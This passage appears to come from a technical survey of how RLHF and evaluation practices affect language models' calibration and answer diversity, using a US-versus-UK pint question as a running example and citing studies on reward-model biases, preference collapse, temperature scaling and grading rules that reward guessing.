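The reward model scores the plain 16 highest, although the two-part reply is worth far more on average. A comparison records that an American prefers 16, but not that the difference is tiny. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for poorer students, so training removes information that matters a great deal to a minority.

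A small change in raters' preferences could change the result. The two-part reply would have the highest Borda count if more than one rater in eight preferred it to their own country's plain answer. At 15%, it would win the count by 57.5% to 55.5%, even though the plain 16 would still beat each rival head-to-head, by 51% to 49% and 60% to 40%. A Borda winner need not be the option that beats every other one head-to-head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda voting.

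Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the Britons in the table pretended to like the two-part reply best, its count would rise to 70% and it would beat the answer 16. They would prefer that result to the one their honest choices produce.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling still ranks replies by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. The pint question doesn't meet that condition, because a rater's country changes the value of "16" a lot and the value of the two-part reply hardly at all. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings would make this possible, because fitting them by least squares converges to the average, but raters with extreme views would then have more influence.

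*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF's shortfall in average value can have no upper limit when the two replies that raters compare are not drawn independently.

### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reply, and training fits

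$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives probabilities to a fixed set of score levels. A wide range suggests that something unseen affects how much people like the reply. Ideally, "16" would get a wide range and the two-part reply a narrow one, and a cautious trainer who maximized the low end of the range would then choose the two-part reply. (The formula treats the scores of the two replies as independent, though, and a rater's country makes 16 good exactly when it makes 20 bad.)

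They tested the method on a well-known dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected that something was missing. They then tested each reward model on prompts designed to trick chatbots. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred a harmful reply to a safe one 25% of the time. The version with score levels did so 32% of the time when judged by its average score, but only 13% when judged by the lowest hundredth of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

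Zhang and colleagues had similar success with reward distributions trained on every rater's label. Their models scored 0.16 higher than standard ones at telling divisive pairs from pairs on which raters agreed, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, accept the reward model's 60/40 split but object to how fine-tuning uses it. Because the optimum multiplies the raters' odds by the reference model's, a bias in the reference model survives even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, if the reference model never answers 20, the trained model never does either, however many raters want it.

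Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\ln \pi$, which makes the objective for the pint question

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i - \ln \pi_i).$$

By the same reasoning as for the KL penalty, the best $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e^{r_i}$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so a reward gap of 0.41 gives a 60/40 split regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

In a real language model, the same bonus would also reward spreading probability over gibberish. The version they ran therefore applies it only to text to which the reference model gives a probability above some threshold, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. These are their results for Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, at a beta of 1 and a threshold of 0.3:

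| Measure | KL penalty | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity (lower means more predictable text) | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

On a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, the divergence fell from 1.16 to 0.68. So the method moves the model toward the reward model's preferences, but the replies more than double in length, and entropy falls even though the bonus is meant to raise it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on fewer replies. They call their way of separating natural from unnatural text "somewhat arbitrary".

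Matching whole strings also favours answers that can be worded in more ways. If a model can write "16" in ten ways and "20" in only one, and each wording of 16 is 1.5 times as likely as the wording of 20, it will answer 16 about 94% of the time. Length causes a similar problem in the experiments. The reference model usually gave one of two sampled replies nearly all the probability, and Xiao and colleagues tentatively attribute this to differences in length, since each extra token lowers a reply's probability. Extreme odds between two strings are therefore weak evidence that a model has dropped a minority opinion.

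*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also attributes the problem to the KL penalty, but proposes a more flexible fix. The penalty is the sum of two terms, one that rewards entropy and one that rewards text that is likely under the reference model, and the paper gives each its own coefficient. A trainer can then flatten the distribution without weakening the term that keeps the text fluent. In its experiments, models trained this way solved more hard problems under repeated sampling and represented a wider range of opinions.

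Matching the proportions of raters' answers may not be the right goal for a model. On the pint question, a matched model gives the right answer less often than one that always answers 16. Xiao and colleagues have in mind cases where the proportion itself matters, such as a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish for its menu. But a manager who asks a matched model once gets one dish and learns nothing about the proportion. A reply that stated the proportion would be more useful.

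### How raters and reward models score doubt

Words help only if training doesn't penalize them. In the Borda table, the two-part reply lost because of a slight preference for plain answers, and there is good evidence that real raters have a related preference. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and for expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters had rejected and 4.47% of those they had chosen. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They disliked expressions of doubt but didn't favour expressions of certainty, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

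A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with reply openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that 99.7% of raters would prefer the plain version. The raters' own choices were far less one-sided, though the model had trained on full replies, which are unlike these short openings.

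Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence by holding the reply fixed. They took pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models and added a line to each stating a confidence from 0 to 10. Both reward models they examined consistently gave a higher reward to a reply with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 than to the same reply with 0 to 3, whether the reply was good or bad.

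*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias two years later. It tested five reward models, including the one then leading a public ranking, on four sets of questions. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the direct one to the hedged one.

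Some of the bias is deliberate. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, counts either-or phrasings and words such as "possibly" and "appears". It multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each one beyond an allowed number, whether or not the doubt was justified. Without this penalty, a model could avoid errors by never making a definite claim.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides partly contrary evidence. It found that four reward models preferred vague replies more often than people did, but vagueness is different from doubt. "Pint sizes can vary depending on several factors" is vague but expresses no uncertainty, and it would help neither an American nor a Briton.

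The preference for plain answers harms users. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw only the opening of an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and on hedged openings about 10% of the time, so a bare "16" sounds certain. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), when researchers added hedges to exactly the turns on which an AI partner was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change on correct turns. When the researchers used the AI's own uncertainty to place the hedges, 13 of 42 landed on correct turns, and the effect was no longer significant.

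All these experiments concern expressions of doubt. The answer "16 in the US, 20 in the UK" expresses no doubt, so raters who dislike "I'm not sure" won't necessarily dislike it. A rater who wants one number may still find it evasive or long-winded. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges penalize replies that ask for clarification of an underspecified prompt, even when people are divided about those replies.

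### A taste for familiar text

Raters may also favour an answer because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a base model gives the text. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had scored as equally correct and checked whether the more probable reply got a higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Equal correctness doesn't mean equal quality, though. Typical text may also be clearer, and some of the effect could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

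Substituting this reward into the KL-penalized optimum raises the reference model's probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, so two answers that raters think equally good no longer keep the base model's ratio. With $\alpha = 0.57$, the share of 16 rises from 60% to 65% at $\beta = 1$ and to 94% at $\beta = 0.1$.

*Verbalized Sampling* presents this as a more fundamental cause than the one Xiao and colleagues identify, because collapse would occur even with a perfect reward model and optimizer. The two explanations are closer than that suggests, because the exponent contains both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the bias in the data does serious damage only when the penalty is weak.

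A language model used in place of human raters may share their preference for predictable writing. Post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that it barely increases the model's preference for predictable writing when the model acts as a judge.

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after its method, which requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one. The idea is that the most typical reply to such a request is a varied list, so even a collapsed model can produce one. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly. Asked the pint question this way, a model might reply "16 (0.6), 20 (0.4)", which would show a Briton both answers, whereas a random draw would show only one.

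Asking for probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking only for a list of answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93% of the valid answers when asked only for a list and 87% when also asked for probabilities. With the instructions in the system prompt, the figures were 76% and 78%.

### Disagreement or dislike of doubt

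A model can learn to answer a confident "16" both because its raters' conflicting judgements are pooled and because raters prefer confident answers, but a change in the raters can affect one cause without the other. If half the raters were British, "16" and "20" would score equally, but hedged replies would score as badly as before. If raters did not penalize hedging, a model choosing only between "16" and "20" would still learn the majority's answer.

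The available corrections for overconfidence mostly address the second cause. Fein and colleagues find the direction in a reward model's internal activations that distinguishes hedged from direct answers, and remove it. Afterwards, all five models preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they had got wrong. Leng and colleagues retrain the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on replies that raters chose and low confidence on replies they rejected. With an 8-billion-parameter model giving direct answers, this lowered calibration error on all six of their test sets compared with ordinary RLHF. (Ordinary RLHF had itself lowered the error on four of the six, so a biased reward model doesn't always make the trained model worse calibrated.)

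Neither correction gives the reward model information about who is asking. 60% of raters would choose 16, so under Leng and colleagues' method, 60% of the training examples would favour high confidence in that answer and 40% would favour low confidence. The fitted gap is again 0.41 in favour of high confidence. At a beta of 0.1, a model that started with no preference would state high confidence in that answer 98% of the time, although the answer is right for 60% of the people asking.

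## Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

In this table, confidence is the average probability a model gives to the answers it draws. A model that samples its answers to the pint question at 60/40 is calibrated, while one that always answers 16 has a gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. Reward training moves a model from 60/40 toward always giving the same answer, which makes its calibration worse.

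| Share of draws answering 16 | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A trainer who tracks only accuracy sees an improvement of eight percentage points but misses the accompanying calibration error, which is five times the size of that improvement.

### Is a random draw an honest answer?

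The 60/40 model is calibrated, but someone who asks it a single question can't tell, because the answer is a bare "16" or "20", worded just as a model with one fixed answer would word it. Similarly, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% could announce "rain" on 60% of such mornings and "dry" on the rest. Over a year, the announcements would match the forecaster's beliefs, but listeners would never learn that the chance was 60%, and the forecaster would be wrong more often than one who always said "rain".

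People also tend to take a plain answer at face value, as Zhou and colleagues found in their trivia experiment. If every asker treats the reply as certain, the Brier score of their beliefs (lower is better) is 0.48 when the model samples its answers 60/40 and 0.40 when it always answers 16, so the model with calibrated answer probabilities leaves its users with worse beliefs.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses "honesty" as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. The 60/40 model does well on calibration and arguably on self-knowledge. But a bare "20" comes with no explanation, and 48% of the people asking get the wrong number with no warning. It is therefore hard to call the draw an expression of uncertainty, at least to the person who receives it.

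A better argument for keeping the spread is that something other than the asker can use it. In one experiment, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model five of its own samples before asking whether a particular answer was true, and its judgements improved significantly on short-answer questions. Five samples include both pint sizes 91% of the time with a 60/40 model, but only 5% of the time with a 99/1 model. A system that sees both numbers might write "16 in the US, 20 in the UK", so the spread is useful for producing an honest reply even though no single sample is one.

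### GPT-4 and an early repair

The best-known evidence that post-training (everything that turns a base model into an assistant) damages calibration is a pair of plots OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and took the probability it assigned to each letter from A to D as its confidence in that answer. It then binned these probabilities and plotted how often the answers in each bin were correct. The base model's results lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, but after post-training they were significantly further from it.

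*Why Language Models Hallucinate* labels the two plots "before" and "after" reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's post-training also included supervised training on example replies, so the plots can't show which step worsened calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to separating the steps by comparing three models from one lineage: a base version of Mistral-7B, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with no separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning both use the logarithmic loss, a proper scoring rule, and DPO does not.

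A year before GPT-4, Kadavath and colleagues saw the same loss of calibration in their RLHF models at Anthropic. To correct it, they raised the temperature to 2.5, which takes every probability to the power 0.4 and rescales. They report that using this one temperature for all three of their evaluations "largely fixes calibration issues".

It is a little surprising that a single number should work, because a KL-penalized optimum adds the reward gap divided by beta to the log-odds, while a temperature divides the log-odds. The two operations nearly cancel under a particular assumption. Suppose that the base model is calibrated and that each answer's average reward equals its probability of being right, as it does when graders reward correct answers. The reward gap is then larger on questions where the base model is surer, so the shift is roughly proportional to the original log-odds. With a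 beta of one third, the numbers come out like this for questions with two possible answers:

| Leading answer is right | Probability after training | After raising the temperature to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 95% | 99.6% | 91% |

The beta in the table was chosen to fit the temperature, and real RLHF rewards are messier. Still, the table suggests that the training in 2022 may have been mild enough to preserve most of the information in the probabilities. At a beta of 0.01, the 60% question would need a temperature of about 50.

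Temperature also can't change which answer is more probable. If the trainer's data contained a single copy of the pint question with 20 as the stored answer, the trained model would give 20 the higher probability, and raising the temperature would move the probabilities toward 50/50 but never past it. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

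High temperatures are also risky when a model writes whole sentences. At a temperature of 2.5, a stray token that was 10,000 times less likely than the best one becomes only 40 times less likely. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, so these small probabilities can add up. Raising the temperature is therefore much better suited to measuring a model's confidence than to generating its replies.

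Later work found that one temperature is often not enough. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. Their method therefore predicts a separate temperature for each token, and they report that it improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier correction methods on three benchmarks. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in its replies was substantially better calibrated than its answer probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

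Zhou and colleagues tested whether RLHF models would hedge more at the highest available temperatures. The models still used emphatic wording more often than doubtful wording. Raising the temperature therefore varies the answers without making the wording more doubtful, and a pint model at high temperature would most likely answer "20" more often and just as confidently.

### Confidence during GRPO

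In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration during GRPO training. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its long reasoning mode switched off, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a US competition for school students, with eight samples per problem. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end it was almost equally confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

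Accuracy rose too, which makes ordinary calibration error a poor guide, because a model can close part of the gap just by being right more often. Ma and colleagues therefore use a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident before this training began, then, and GRPO made it moderately worse. (Qwen3-8B is not a base model either, since its developers had already post-trained it.)

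Ma and colleagues describe several measures of confidence, including a score the model writes down and the probability of the whole reply, but they do not name the one they used in this experiment. If it were the probability of a whole 1,000-token solution, a confidence of 0.88 would require a typical token probability of 0.99987, and most of the eight samples for a problem would usually be identical word for word. A stated score or an average over tokens seems more plausible. The rise in confidence is informative whichever measure they used, but it is not safe to treat 0.98 as the probability of the final answer.

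Their theoretical explanation also slightly overstates the case by claiming that every policy with the highest expected accuracy puts all its probability on one reply. Lochab and colleagues proved that any mixture of correct replies does equally well, so the objective alone doesn't require the model to put all its probability on one of them.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on identical data from seven benchmarks. Calibration error was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after GRPO, and the GRPO figure was slightly lower than the starting model's. The paper attributes that drop to higher accuracy. To test this, it measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The starting model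 scored 0.806. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 0.879, but GRPO did not improve it. DPO's results were similar to GRPO's.

Whether reinforcement learning hurts calibration in a given run can therefore depend on the measure. When a question has a knowable answer, accuracy may rise to match confidence. This can't happen on the pint question, because a single bare number is correct at most 60% of the time, however much the model knows about pints.

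#### Frontier models

Outside researchers rarely have the base version of a frontier model, which makes a before-and-after comparison difficult. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a review, still cites the GPT-4 report to support its claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration. It also attributes part of the problem to the chat format, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

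*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on identifying which answer a teenager had written. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and reliably between models, so a high number was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was correct. Guessing an author's age is an unusual task, and models may do better on factual questions.

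Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, one of its 2026 models, declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it can't look anything up. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A model can become more willing to answer with or without a change in calibration. For example, it could correctly estimate that an answer has a 60% chance of being right and still have learned to give it.

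### How good was the base model's spread?

Efforts to repair calibration often aim to recover the base model's probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a good theoretical reason to expect those probabilities to be reasonable. Suppose 16 is the answer 60% of the time in the training text, but the model gives it a probability of 90%. The model's average logarithmic loss is 0.98. Halving the weight on 16 and rescaling changes the probabilities to 82% and 18%, which lowers the loss to 0.80. Matching the training text at 60% and 40% would lower it to 0.67. A model that such a crude correction can improve has not finished training, so a well-trained base model should have little left to correct.

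The paper proves this only for a weak kind of calibration, which compares the model with the data at a single probability threshold. It also concludes that a base model calibrated in this sense must make errors. The 60/40 model is an extreme case, since it is wrong for 48% of askers.

Measurements mostly support the theory. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* grouped sampled answers by meaning and found that base models were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, but that writing out reasoning first can disrupt this calibration. According to the paper, calibration depends on the model having, in effect, a distribution over final answers before it starts writing, which is less likely when the answer depends on a long calculation.

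*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. Pooling the answers to different wordings barely improved the base model's calibration, which suggests that the model was already well calibrated on each wording. The RLHF version's answers depended more on the wording. On the pint question, it might give different odds for "How many fl oz in a pint?" than for the full sentence, although the same mix of people could have typed either.

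But these results are averages over many questions, each of which has a right answer. Suppose a model gives its leading answer 70% on two equally large groups of questions, and that answer is right for 50% of one group and 90% of the other. The model is calibrated on average, but its confidence is 20 points too high on the first group and 20 points too low on the second. Good calibration on MMLU therefore doesn't establish that a base model splits its probability 60/40 on the pint question.

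Calibration also depends on the answer format. Kadavath and colleagues got good calibration from base models of up to 52 billion parameters by listing the options with letters. When they replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. An ambiguous question often calls for a similar answer, such as "it depends on the country". A model whose relative probabilities for 16 and 20 are well calibrated may still give such an answer too little probability.

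Even a perfect base model would match how often its training text continues with 16, rather than the share of people asking who are American. If 80% of the relevant text is American, the model should answer 16 on 80% of samples. That rate is 20 points too high if 60% of the people asking are American, even before any reinforcement learning.

#### The curse of ambiguity

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) show in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that a neural network learns a next-token distribution less accurately when more tokens are plausible. They use "ambiguity" more broadly than usual, to describe any distribution spread over many tokens. In this sense, "Name a drink" is very ambiguous and the pint question is only slightly ambiguous.

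Their basic case is a context that $k$ different tokens can follow, all equally likely. They analyse the last layer of a language model, which turns an internal vector of $h$ numbers (an embedding) into scores for a vocabulary of $d$ tokens. In a simplified version of this layer, each context adds its own pattern to one shared table of $h \times d$ weights, and the patterns interfere with each other. A context with $k$ plausible tokens changes $k$ of the outputs, so with $n$ contexts the interference has a variance of about

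$$\frac{nk}{hd}.$$

The layer recalls its contexts correctly as long as this noise is smaller than the signal, so the number of contexts it can store is proportional to $hd/k$. Storing two plausible continuations takes about as much capacity as storing two separate facts.

The embedding dimension $h$ must also be at least $2k$ to represent every possible set of $k$ tokens, even with ideal embeddings. Two pint sizes need only four dimensions, which is no constraint for a real model, but representing sets of hundreds of drinks could be a constraint.

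Learning also slows as the number of plausible next tokens, $k$, grows. Early in training, the error falls at a rate proportional to $1/k$, because each plausible token appears less often. Later, the error remaining after the same amount of training is roughly proportional to $k$. Training also uses one sampled token at a time instead of the full distribution, which adds noise that keeps the error from reaching zero at a fixed learning rate. This noise is absent when only one token can follow, and two equally likely tokens produce half of the maximum.

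Zucchet and colleagues tested this on a small transformer, using artificial text with known probabilities. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the model's errors were larger for the more ambiguous ones. They then compared the 1-billion- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base models on ordinary text. The models' predictions differed more where the larger model gave many continuations substantial probability. They acknowledge that the larger model only approximates the true probabilities. The two models could also share errors, which this comparison would miss.

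In the artificial text, the model gave some probability to tokens that could not follow. This made its output more random than the source, which is the opposite of mode collapse. A base model might likewise occasionally answer the pint question with 12 or 18. Slight sharpening would make such a model more accurate, so some of post-training's changes to the probabilities may be improvements.

The curse is weaker in larger models and in models that can exploit regularities in the text. Zucchet and colleagues expect it to persist in rare contexts and in fine-tuning on distributions unlike the original text. For a two-way split on a common question, it probably causes much less error than the difference between readers of American text and actual users.

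### Restoring spread with supervised training

If the logarithmic loss produces reasonable odds in the first place, more training with it might restore them. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tried this on 12 post-trained models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They prompted the models for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. They trained on 24 families of distributions and kept 12 others for testing.

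Two ways of training the model to match a target distribution gave similar results. The first trains it on the correct probability of every next token. For example, if the target were 16 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, and the model wrote numbers digit by digit, the first token should be "1" 60% of the time and "2" 40% of the time, and "6" should always follow "1". The second method draws many numbers from the distribution and trains the model to predict them, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It needed about ten times as many updates as the first.

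Fine-tuning reduced the distance between the models' samples and the target by a median factor of two to four on the unfamiliar distributions. No single temperature gave the original models both valid numbers and a good fit. Even with the best temperature chosen for each prompt afterwards, only the smallest original model did better than its fine-tuned versions.

The training also affected requests with no stated distribution, such as naming a random city. These are results for four of the models with the method that sets every token's probability:

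| Model | First tokens covering 90% of probability | Distinct answers in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 → 536 | 11% → 49% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.3 → 63 | 6% → 40% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28 → 289 | 36% → 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29 → 86 | 36% → 19% |

After training, eight of the 12 models gave significantly more distinct answers. Llama's results show that a wider choice of first token does not guarantee more varied answers. Arithmetic got worse, perhaps because the training rewarded short replies without reasoning. However, predictions of ordinary text mostly stayed as good as before or improved, so the method had not simply flattened all the probabilities.

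Baldelli and colleagues explicitly use "calibration" to mean matching an intended distribution rather than knowing how likely one is to be right. A model with this training might well follow the instruction "answer 16 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4". But the pint question contains no such instruction, and the training doesn't teach a model what share of askers is British. A model that generally varies its answers might also do so on questions with only one right answer, which could partly explain the loss in arithmetic performance.

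Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, start from human answers instead of mathematical formulas. They measure spread by collision probability, the chance that two independent draws agree:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i^2.$$

When people split 60/40 on the pint question, the sum of the squared answer shares is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. For a model that always gives the same answer, the sum is 1, so the ratio of the model's figure to the human one is about 1.92. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

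Four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters were fine-tuned on responses to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, asked a survey question and listed the options. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was close to 1. A little fine-tuning raised the fourth model's ratio on one survey to 2.22, but with more than about 3,000 training examples, every model was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

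This is partly because random error in fitting tends to look like concentration. Suppose that fine-tuning on small samples gives a 50/50 model half the time and a 70/30 model the other half. The average model is 60/40, which has a collision probability of 0.52, but the two models' collision probabilities are 0.50 and 0.58, which average 0.54. A systematic bias can add to this effect or outweigh it, so small datasets can also leave a model too varied. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference in collision probability is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so as the model's odds approach the human ones, its spread must approach the human spread too.

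The converse fails. A model that answers 16 on 40% of samples and 20 on 60% also has a collision probability of 0.52 and a perfect ratio of 1, with the two answers the wrong way round. (Skobelev and colleagues check the fit to the full distribution separately.)

This study is much closer to the pint question than the other one, because many people in the same demographic group give different answers to the same survey question, and the prompt does not show which of them the model should simulate. The experiment shows that ordinary supervised training can teach a model the right amount of spread for an aliased input, given a few thousand examples from the right population. But a survey simulation should vary its answers as people do, while a person asking about pints wants the answer that applies to them. A developer with enough labelled pint questions could train a model back to a 60/40 split,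 but it would be right less often than a model that always answers 16, and it still wouldn't mention that there are two kinds of pint.

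## Questions graded only right or wrong

A model that can't tell which pint someone means could also reply "I don't know" or ask "Which country are you in?" Most tests of language models give no credit for either reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is a major reason why models keep confidently stating falsehoods. The argument first appeared in the September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and the 2026 version, published in *Nature*, tests a remedy.

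### Why guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct reply and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. At least one possible reply must have some chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than the 0 for abstaining. A guess with no chance of being right also scores 0, so guessing instead of abstaining never lowers the expected score.

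The proof represents the model's uncertainty as a set of possible graders, each with a probability. In the pint question, the grader accepts 16 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4. Either number therefore earns a positive score on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Asking which country the user is in also earns 0, although it would be the most sensible reply in a real conversation.

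Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, a broken fix and "I couldn't solve this" both count as failures. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user chats out of 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so guessing may score better than admitting uncertainty there too. Some less prominent benchmarks do reward abstention. For example, a test of social bias includes questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer.

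Accuracy alone can rank models misleadingly. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told always to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, despite making nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini did slightly better when both had to answer, so its lower accuracy came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

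### Charging for errors

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty $L$ for a wrong answer and give 0 for an abstention. If an answer is right with probability $q$, its expected score is

$$q - L(1-q),$$

which is above zero only if $q$ exceeds the threshold

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A grader can create the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for an abstention. With a penalty of 3, or equivalently 75% credit for abstaining, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. The rule goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970.

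| Reply to the pint question | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 16 and 20 at 60/40 | 0.52 | 0.04 | −0.92 | −3.80 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model should therefore answer 16 when $L$ is 1 and abstain when it is 3. The best reply changes at $L = 1.5$, where the threshold is 60%. Even with the penalty, randomizing can't improve on the best single reply, because the expected score is still linear in the probabilities of the replies.

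The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation. Expanding an acronym incorrectly does less harm than misstating an elevator's capacity limit. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that the prompt should state the scoring rule, which they call an "open rubric", and they want the main benchmarks to do this. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. OpenAI explains in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that adding a few tests of uncertainty would not be enough while the main benchmarks still reward lucky guesses.

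### Testing the rule on four frontier models

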